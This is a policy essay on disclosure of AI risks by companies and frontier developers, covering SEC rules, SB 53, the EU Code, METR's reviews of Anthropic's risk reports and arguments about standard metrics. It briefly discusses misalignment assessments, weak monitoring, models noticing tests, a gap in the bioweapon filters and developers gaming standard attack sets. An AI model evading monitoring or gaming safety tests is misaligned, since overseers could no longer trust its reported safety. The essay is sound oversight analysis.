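*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT FutureTech, is the broadest check on which AI risks companies acknowledge. It covers the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The study used each company's annual report and any other official documents that discussed AI risks or governance, 539 in all. A language model matched passages to a list of 24 AI risks, and people reviewed the result for every company and every risk. A company received credit for recognising a risk even if it described no response.

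Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. They counted each randomly chosen company nine times because it represented nine of the other 900.

This seems inconsistent with the 72% of S&P 500 companies that name an AI risk. Many of the 1,000 companies are outside the United States and don't file a 10-K, which may explain some of the difference. Different definitions of risk probably explain more. A company that warns only that AI laws may raise its costs, or that rivals may adopt AI faster, has disclosed a material risk to investors. Neither warning fits easily into the MIT list, which focuses on how AI could harm people, institutions and security.

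The companies that did acknowledge risks focused on a few. Among the 100 largest, 41% mentioned discrimination and 35% mentioned weapons and cyber attacks, while none mentioned the concentration of power or developers racing at the expense of safety. Saeri and colleagues compared the results with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts and found no sign that companies were more likely to acknowledge the risks the experts thought most severe (correlation −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28). Companies did acknowledge a risk more often when the experts judged their sector more vulnerable to it, but they still left out 77% of the risks to which the experts judged their sector "extremely vulnerable".

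Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose models, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination and only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. The sample covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Saeri and colleagues also excluded system cards, where developers are most likely to discuss misalignment. The 15% therefore shows how rarely misalignment appears in documents written for the general public and shareholders. With only 13 companies, one more acknowledgement would have raised it to 23%.

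A company that doesn't disclose a risk may still be managing it. Saeri and colleagues asked companies for corrections, and 16 of the 173 that received the email replied. The researchers gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, so the study doesn't cover much of what companies have published since. They had also hoped to match each risk with the company's safeguards against it. Although 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some safeguards, few gave enough detail to show which risk each one addressed.

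Saeri and colleagues propose that every large company report on a short common list of risks, then add others according to its sector and its role in AI. A bank would report on AI-enabled fraud, for example, and a bank that deploys AI would also report on the risks of AI agents interacting. Companies would also have to link each safeguard to a risk. As a precedent, they cite a study which found that listed UK companies required to report their emissions cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. However, emissions reports contain a quantity that managers can reduce, whereas a list of acknowledged risks would show only that a company had thought about them.

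The materiality-first plan would close only part of the gap that Saeri and colleagues found. Companies often leave out risks to the public, and a rule that covers only what matters to investors lets them continue.

### Boilerplate and the SEC's plans

Atkins's own complaint is that risk factors are too long. *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (Foley & Lardner, 2026) reports that he called them disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers" in a February 2026 speech. He recalled that regulators expected two or three pages when the SEC extended the requirement to annual reports in 2005. Fortune 500 companies now average 13 pages, according to a figure cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues.

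This happens because a company that has warned of a danger has a defence if it occurs and shareholders sue, while adding a paragraph about AI takes almost no effort. In his July speech, Atkins also described companies that keep a disclosure simply because a competitor has one.

He has suggested two remedies. One is a general risk repository, a public list of hazards common to most industries that companies could refer to without repeating it. The other is a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability for failing to disclose the effects of widely publicised events reasonably likely to affect most companies. Foley & Lardner notes that courts would have to decide what that phrase means.

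Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce supports a safe harbour. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, made the opposite point about common risks, saying it helps investors most to know how each company is exposed and what its contingency plans are.

That objection matters for AI. If hundreds of companies build products on one model and it fails for a week, the repository might already contain a sentence about unreliable AI suppliers, but an investor would want to know that one company stood to lose a fifth of its sales while another could switch to a different model within an hour. Depending on how it is worded, a safe harbour might protect the first company even if it had never mentioned its dependence on the model. Strauss and colleagues want companies to disclose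 that kind of dependence every year.

By late November 2026 the SEC had not proposed a rule based on either idea. It had proposed half-yearly reporting, simpler company categories and shorter disclosure of executive pay, but no meaningful litigation reform, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). Changes to the business, risk and governance sections of Regulation S-K were still to come, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026).

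Those changes may include a "materiality overlay", which Atkins said could be helpful. It would let a company omit any information Regulation S-K calls for that it judged immaterial. The 10-K could still have an AI section under such a rule, but each company would decide which of the section's questions to answer.

### A frontier developer's filing

The plan that Strauss and colleagues published in October 2025 had an obvious gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private and did not file these reports. The JOBS Act of 2012 had made it easier for large companies to stay private. It raised the threshold at which a company must register with the SEC from 500 shareholders to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth, income or expertise. Employees paid in shares don't count, and a fund that pools many people's money can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count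 each person who invests through such a fund and cap the money a company can raise privately before it must register.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration statement a company submits before first selling shares to the public. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, about seven times the average in Fortune 500 annual reports. A first filing from a company in a young industry has more to explain, so the length alone doesn't prove Atkins right about boilerplate. The filing also covers subjects such as spending on computing power, models that notice they are being tested, and insurance, for readers who may never open a system card.

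The strongest argument for disclosing AI risks in a registration statement is its legal force. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if the statement is materially false or incomplete, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A developer's voluntary publications give investors no equivalent protection.

However, SEC rules don't require a company to give a probability, error rate or likely cost for any risk factor, or to use the same measures as its competitors. Anthropic can warn investors in its risk factors that attackers could manipulate its agents without saying there how often they succeed. The 1.0% figure for prompt injection comes from the September system card, and the "low" estimate for catastrophe from misaligned models comes from the August risk report. Anthropic wrote neither document to estimate what such an event would cost its shareholders,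 so investors have to work that out themselves.

The next developers to go public may face lighter rules. According to A&O Shearman, the SEC's proposal on company categories would give every newly public company at least five years before the full requirements applied, and would exempt companies in the lighter category from having an outside auditor check their financial controls. The firm expects the SEC to adopt some of its pending rules in early 2027. If this proposal is among them, a frontier developer could go public that year and not face the full requirements until 2032.

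## The case for reporting to regulators and expert assessors

Even a very large developer could not pay for all the damage from a big enough disaster, so reports to investors understate dangers that would fall mainly on the public. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one in 10,000 risk each year that its model will help someone cause a $5 trillion disaster. The expected annual loss is $500 million to the public but at most $5 million to shareholders, who could sensibly ignore a risk that a government could not.

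Supporters of expert review want developers to send detailed evidence to governments and independent specialists, and to publish a summary for everyone else. One reason is security, because a full account of how testers got a model to plan an attack on a water system would also help an attacker.

Most readers also don't know which details matter. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, in which the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, judged this the most serious issue in the report, while most coverage led with the higher misalignment rating. A biosecurity specialist would probably have focused on the gap first. But the episode also supports publication, because a journalist could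 find the passage only after Anthropic had published it.

### Who would report what to whom

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of the idea, in which the commercial sensitivity of a developer's information determines who receives it. The ten contributors came from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind.

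Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, training data, computing power and planned training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information on risks, including test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. They would also receive information on safeguards, staff screening and security, including cases where the company's procedures had failed.

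Under what Kolt and colleagues call differential disclosure, a developer would share different information with different audiences. If a model found an unknown flaw in banking software during a test, the developer would tell all three audiences what the model did and how the company responded, but would tell only the government how it had trained the model. Kolt and colleagues would also allow disclosure to differ within government, so that a cybersecurity agency might see evidence that other departments wouldn't.

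Other developers and experts could receive some reports without the company's name, although they might still guess the company from the tests. Only developers that contribute information would get any back, which would give companies a reason to join. Developers could pay a bond when they enter the scheme and recover it in stages as they report in good faith.

Safeguards can be hard to separate from trade secrets because a training method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so a developer could classify it as either. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and give examples instead of a precise rule. They also leave open whether reports should be due on fixed dates or when a model reaches a certain level of ability.

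A duty to disclose test results could lead a cautious legal department to order fewer tests. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part. The SEC chair's version would instead protect them from liability for omissions.

Kolt and colleagues did not include the general public among the recipients. They expected American reports to go to bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute. President Biden's executive order already required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and the European Union have since written their own rules, all of which provide for some publication.

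### The rules in December 2026

| Regime | Who it covers | What developers report | Who reads it | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; report on each new model; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
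| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, on similar thresholds | Safety framework and model reports, much as in California | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign; the safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ operations | Model documentation form; safety framework; safety and security report on each model | The EU's AI Office; national authorities and companies that build on the model, for parts of the form | Summaries of safety documents where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
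| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs | Any developer of advanced AI that volunteers | Answers to a questionnaire on seven themes | Anyone | The completed questionnaire | None |

California's law defines catastrophic risk by harm to the public, regardless of the effect on the developer's finances. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

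Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, and the state may be able to check the full version later.

The duty to report on internal use would give the government information that few outsiders could get otherwise. Developers use their newest models in their own research before selling them, so a model might pose a danger before it has customers or a system card. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that danger, normally every three months. The state's public-records law exempts these summaries, so the public does not see them.

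New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so a developer should be able to use much of the same material for both, but a different office in each state will read it. Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents.

The European rules call for more detailed reporting but less public disclosure. The AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and signing the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Signatories fill in the Code's documentation form with details such as the model's size, training data and energy use. Each item is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or the companies that build on the model, which is close to what Kolt and colleagues meant by differential disclosure. Authorities receive their items on request.

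Developers of models with systemic risk must also give the AI Office a safety and security report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, outsiders need it to assess or reduce systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, The Next Web reported that month.

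The European and Californian compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would normally fall under Europe's safety rules but not California's. Anyone comparing developers across the two regimes would first have to find the models that both cover.

The Hiroshima framework has the widest readership, but its content is the weakest. It grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023, and the OECD launched it in February 2025. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, protect their systems and govern themselves, and anyone can read the answers side by side. But the answers are mostly prose and each company chooses its own evidence, so two developers can both say they test for dangerous capabilities without giving any comparable figures.

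### What developers promise in their frameworks

California's SB 53 and the EU Code both rely on safety frameworks that companies write themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, though it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that commits to less in its framework therefore has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

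Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was in things that some developer had already agreed to do.

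The gap was widest in governance, where the median developer scored 20% and copying the best practices of its peers would have raised that to 75%. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal auditors. Governance is also the area where developers could most easily borrow practices from other industries, since a board committee at an AI company can work much like one at a bank. On analysing and evaluating risk, even the combination of best practices scored only 39%.

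All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and some judged their risk by comparison with competitors. If every developer judged risk this way, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its promises. Stelling and colleagues would prefer companies to state a probability and severity. A regulator could then ask two companies for the same two numbers, even if it doubted how well either could estimate them.

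These scores rate documents, so a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues checked mainly whether a commitment was present, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. The benchmark came from earlier work that SaferAI staff had helped to write. The scores date from 2025, and Anthropic has since dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The scores are still good evidence that the documents were too loose for a regulator to enforce, but they do not show that the companies were unsafe.

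### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

A government that receives a long safety argument needs someone to check it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has come closest to doing this.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presents METR's October review of the August document. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their text but made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but kept their conclusions.

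Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability will become a weaker reason as the models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They were much less certain about Anthropic's argument than about its conclusion, which a reader who saw only the word "low" in both documents would miss.

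Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version, and those examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This strongly supports sending full reports to experts.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. That section covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage it. METR received a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the data covered about 11 weeks and that METR also interviewed staff.

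METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. According to KSL, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The public therefore knows that an expert considered a figure too low, but cannot see the evidence behind the correction.

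Outside review can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) issued an original and an updated version of its review of the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, and expected Anthropic to make the revisions to the public report that the update anticipated. An appendix explains how the two versions of the review differ.

METR has also tried the same exercise across companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single four-week period. Because one assessor examined the same question at all four companies over the same period, the report avoids several of the differences that make developers' own reports hard to compare, though the companies still controlled what METR could see.

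### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared the arrangement to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

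President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

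None of the four layers sends a report to the government or the public. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a passage on giving customers and the public confidence in the technology, but under the accord they would have to take the technology largely on trust. The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

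Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted text.

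Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and in the lowest an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working under those terms on the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, which disclosed the gap in the filters. Readers would need to know an evaluator's tier before deciding how much weight to give a favourable review, because an evaluator that needs approval to publish might find a serious problem and never be able to report it.

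### Making audits compulsory

Amodei's banking comparison does not hold in one respect. A bank supervisor works for the state and can stay whether or not the bank likes the findings, while Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement.

Kolt and colleagues had already proposed that, if reporting became law, regulators should approve independent auditors to help detect false reports, and penalise companies that misreported negligently or on purpose. This would answer the questions about auditors that the accord leaves open.

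Existing law only partly provides for outside assessment. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The EU Code requires independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

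The accord's signatories accept that it may one day make sense to turn its steps into law. Anthropic has sent mixed signals on how far such a law should go. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, and that he has called for the government to have the power to block model releases. But a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing.

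### Staff, independence and buyers

Reports to officials achieve little if nobody in the office can judge them. Kolt and colleagues concede that recipients may be unable to protect, analyse or respond to what they receive. California sends its summaries to an office that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so a technical argument about a model's hidden aims could easily go unread.

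Kolt and colleagues would spread the work among specialist agencies, bring in outside experts and give regulators money to build their skills. The work needn't take many people. If each of the accord's six signatories had a six-person team, the size of METR's at Anthropic, 36 people would be enough. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because the developers want to hire the same people.

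That shortage raises an objection about independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that the company can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence rules for accountants.

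KSL reported that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but that developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that both choose who reviews them. Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it for money or operations. An organisation that needs a company's models to do its work can avoid holding shares in the company more easily than it can avoid depending on it operationally.

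METR's findings are the best evidence that it has not been captured by the company it reviews. It reported that Anthropic's argument on misalignment was inadequate, that the company's public account understated acceleration and that the company might have crossed a warning threshold. It published the last two findings shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale. This doesn't show that the next evaluator would be as frank, or that METR would keep its access after a finding that prevented an Anthropic product launch. A regulator that chose the evaluator and guaranteed its access would deal with both problems.

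Confidential reports are of limited use to buyers, who can't read them. A public summary helps most when it explains how the check was done as well as what it found. In its reviews, METR discloses what it could see, whether the company could censor the text and whether it did, where METR agreed, and which evidence persuaded it. Other evaluators could answer those questions in a fixed format now, without waiting for a common measure of risk. But a hospital choosing between two AI assistants would learn from the answers only how far to trust each developer's account of catastrophic risk, not which assistant was more likely to leak its patients' records.

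## The case against standardising now

A hospital choosing between two AI assistants would like one number for how often each leaks patients' records under attack. Sceptics of early standards expect that number to become misleading once developers know how testers produce it. Suppose both assistants leak in 8% of attacks when a new law makes developers publish their results on a standard set of attacks. One developer trains its model to resist the attacks in that set and cuts its published rate to 1%, but new attacks still succeed 8% of the time. The other makes general improvements that cut its rate to 4% on both the standard set and new attacks. A hospital comparing the published rates would choose the first assistant, even though it leaks twice as often under new attacks.

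Goodhart's law holds that when people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, cite a study which concluded that report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected patients. A hospital can improve its results by operating on healthier people. An AI developer could similarly improve its reported figures by narrowing its definition of an incident or counting ordinary experiments as safety work.

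Tomei and colleagues worry about safety-washing, or publishing material that makes a company look safer than the evidence supports. They compare it to greenwashing in sustainability reports, which they blame on inconsistent metrics, and they expect a standard framework to prevent it in AI. They don't measure how common safety-washing is. A standard would stop each company from picking the figures that make it look best, but it would also give companies more reason to manipulate the standard figures, because every buyer would be comparing them.

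If an outside tester keeps the attacks secret and replaces them regularly, training on old ones helps a developer much less. But replacing the attacks makes it harder to compare their success rates from one year to the next.

### Poor measures and false comfort

A standard can also outlive its usefulness. In 2025 Tomei and colleagues named three benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and MMLU, as examples of metrics that developers already shared. Leading models now score so close to the top on all three that the results barely distinguish them. A law that had adopted those tests would now require developers to report figures that are almost useless to buyers. By contrast, American lenders have had to state the cost of credit in a uniform way since 1968, and that measure has lasted because the arithmetic of a loan doesn't change.

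Saeri and colleagues recount that imperfect early climate reports supplied the experience that the later rules needed. Supporters of standards can cite this history, but sceptics can accept most of it too, since the mandates came last.

In the United States, an ambitious mandate may be more likely to be rescinded than to be locked in too early. The SEC adopted detailed climate rules in March 2024 and suspended them a month later, when opponents challenged them in court. In May 2026 it proposed to rescind them entirely, arguing that they exceeded its authority and cost more than the information was worth. A&O Shearman doubts that the agency's current deregulation programme will necessarily outlast the administration either. New commissioners could likewise move to rescind an AI rule that their predecessors adopted.

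Even an accurate figure can reassure people too much. If a developer finds no leaks in 1,000 independent test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, using the conventional 95% confidence limit. Across ten million similar conversations, that would mean 30,000 leaks. A purchasing manager who reads "no failures in 1,000 tests" probably won't do the calculation. A framework could easily address this by requiring developers to report the upper limit alongside the result.

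### Information that nobody uses

The broadest objection is that mandated disclosure generally fails. Two law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), reached this conclusion in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* after surveying research on whether such rules work. They also found several hundred statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois that require disclosures, from the terms of loans to the practices of dog breeders. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book that followed, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

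Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure fails because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, the company must measure them correctly and explain them clearly, and the reader must find them, understand them and act on them. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). They also argue that disclosure drives out better regulation. A government that had made AI developers publish a table of metrics might feel less pressure to restrict what they sell.

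Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to the standard package of facts that a law makes one party give to another, but they don't claim that information never helps people. Most of their examples concern borrowers, patients and shoppers. A common AI framework would be such a package, but many of its readers would be insurers, auditors and purchasing staff, whose jobs include reading it. The objection therefore applies less to them than to a patient or a small shopkeeper. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues more broadly that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work.

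### Emissions reports in the United Kingdom

In 2013 the UK began to require listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, tracked industrial sites owned by those companies and by listed companies elsewhere in Europe over the ten years around the new requirement. They compared the changes in the two groups, so that a recession affecting both equally wouldn't look like an effect of the law. Emissions from the UK-owned sites fell by 8% relative to the others, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI. The companies' gross margins did not change significantly.

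Emissions from each site were already in a public European register, and more than two-thirds of the UK companies had joined a voluntary reporting scheme. The law mainly added a total for the whole company, in a document that investors read. Downar and colleagues attribute the emissions cuts to pressure from people who could now see that total easily.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft by Downar and colleagues put it at 14–18%, depending on the statistical specification. Jouvenot and Krueger's *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (2019) estimated about 16% for the same law, but it relied on voluntary reports and outside estimates, whereas the 8% figure uses verified data. Downar and colleagues couldn't track sites outside Europe, so they couldn't rule out that some companies moved emissions there. The same regulations also introduced other environmental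 reporting, which may have contributed to the effect.

Mining accidents are a closer parallel to AI incidents. Downar and colleagues cite evidence that mines became safer for workers after an American law required mine owners to disclose accidents and safety citations in their annual reports. Here too, regulators had already published the information.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years the best-known success of disclosure was the hygiene grade card in Los Angeles County restaurant windows. The county introduced the cards in January 1998, two months after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before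 the cards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California and to other digestive illnesses.

The hospital result was important evidence because inspection scores might have risen simply because inspectors marked more leniently once a low grade could hurt a business. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to cover 1983 to 2009 and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. Southern California's salmonella outbreak, the largest in the state, peaked in 1994, and admissions were still falling when Los Angeles introduced the cards. The original method found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

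Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, maintained that admissions fell relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought the grades were unlikely to have had this effect across more than 55,000 square miles. They traced the outbreak mainly to a single egg ranch and noted that any effect of the grades should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually.

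Ho and colleagues make the stronger argument. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the grades probably influenced where people ate. But without the hospital result, lenient marking could again explain some of the higher scores.

Governments also took false comfort from the 20% figure, which nobody checked for almost 15 years. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after Jin and Leslie published, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

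### The SEC's cyber rule

Strauss and colleagues want to copy the SEC's 2023 cyber rule for AI. The evidence is better for the rule's incident reports than for its annual descriptions.

*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, finds that companies have disclosed breaches much faster since the SEC's disclosure rule took effect. The first reports are shorter and less specific than before, but companies more often discuss materiality and file updates. Share prices react more strongly to these filings than to other breach announcements, even after allowing for the severity of the breach. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (Block, 2025) finds that share prices fell on average after companies reported a material incident, and fell further at smaller companies.

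The SEC's cybersecurity incident disclosure rule took time to settle. By February 2025 only 26 companies had used the new item (law firm Debevoise, 2025), and many early filers reported that the incident had no material effect. According to National Law Review's *5 Trends Under SEC's New Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Rule*, companies increasingly reported other incidents under a voluntary heading after SEC staff clarified that the item was only for material ones. An AI rule would probably need a similar correction, because "material AI incident" is a newer idea than "material cyber incident".

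Investors showed much less interest in the annual section on how companies manage cyber risk. Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, analysed 3,440 of these sections from 2024 and found minimal reaction in share prices, analysts' calls or downloads of the filings. Sections from companies with past incidents did not differ noticeably from the rest. Investors may have found the text uninformative, or may already have learned what mattered from earlier reports. Industry experts told the researchers that the main benefit was making companies document their own procedures.

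These studies measure what investors learned but don't establish whether companies suffered fewer breaches, so the rule is still a weak precedent for the claim that disclosure makes products safer.

### Sustainability reports and ratings

Sceptics worry most about the precedent of sustainability reporting, where companies published a great deal before they agreed on what to measure. CIGI's *AI-Related Risk* (2023), by Witzel and Bhargava, notes that more than 90% of S&P 500 companies published sustainability reports, but that the transparency and quality of their data varied considerably. It also cites research finding that existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings were poorly suited to judging AI. Witzel and Bhargava both work with a company that sells AI governance software, and they favour adding AI to ESG reporting once its standards converge.

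Downar and colleagues suggest that emissions fared better than other sustainability topics because emissions have a common unit. There is no accepted way to measure whether labour practices are "sustainable", so outsiders can hardly verify an improvement. Improvements under a heading such as "model safety" would be hard to verify for the same reason.

### When disclosure changed conduct

| Regime | What companies reported | Who could act on it | Who checked it | What changed |
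|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK emissions reports | A total in tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Investors, customers, staff | Independent verifiers, for the site data | Emissions fell by about 8% |
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | A letter in the window | Diners | County inspectors | Scores and spending responded; any effect on illness is doubtful |
| SEC cyber-incident reports | A dated event, in prose | Investors | Mainly the company, under threat of penalties | Faster news and falls in share prices |
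| SEC annual cyber sections | A description of procedures | Investors | Mainly the company, under threat of penalties | Little visible reaction |
| Sustainability reports | Many measures, often of the company's choosing | Investors, campaigners | Varies | Data of uneven quality |

The UK emissions-reporting law had a simple measure, readers who could put pressure on companies, and a check on accuracy. Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades had all three and may not have made anyone healthier, so these features don't guarantee success. One difference is that emissions are themselves part of the harm, while a hygiene score is only a rough guide to who will fall ill. A count of confirmed leaks from an AI assistant is more like an emissions figure, and a benchmark score is more like a hygiene score.

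This supports the sceptics' case against standardising many test scores now, but it doesn't justify delaying all standards. An insurer could act on a verified count of leaks, reported with how much the system was used, even if nobody had agreed how to score a model's general safety.

### Secrets and dangerous detail

When the SEC proposed its cyber rule, trade associations warned that detailed disclosures could show attackers how a company defends itself. Haapamäki and Sihvonen accept that a vague report may therefore reflect sensible security. But a company with poor defences can write an equally vague report, and an outsider can't tell them apart. AI developers have the same problem when they describe how someone got past their safeguards.

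Tiered access, as in Kolt and colleagues' scheme, is the best answer, provided that the experts who read the full account are free to object to unjustified redactions.

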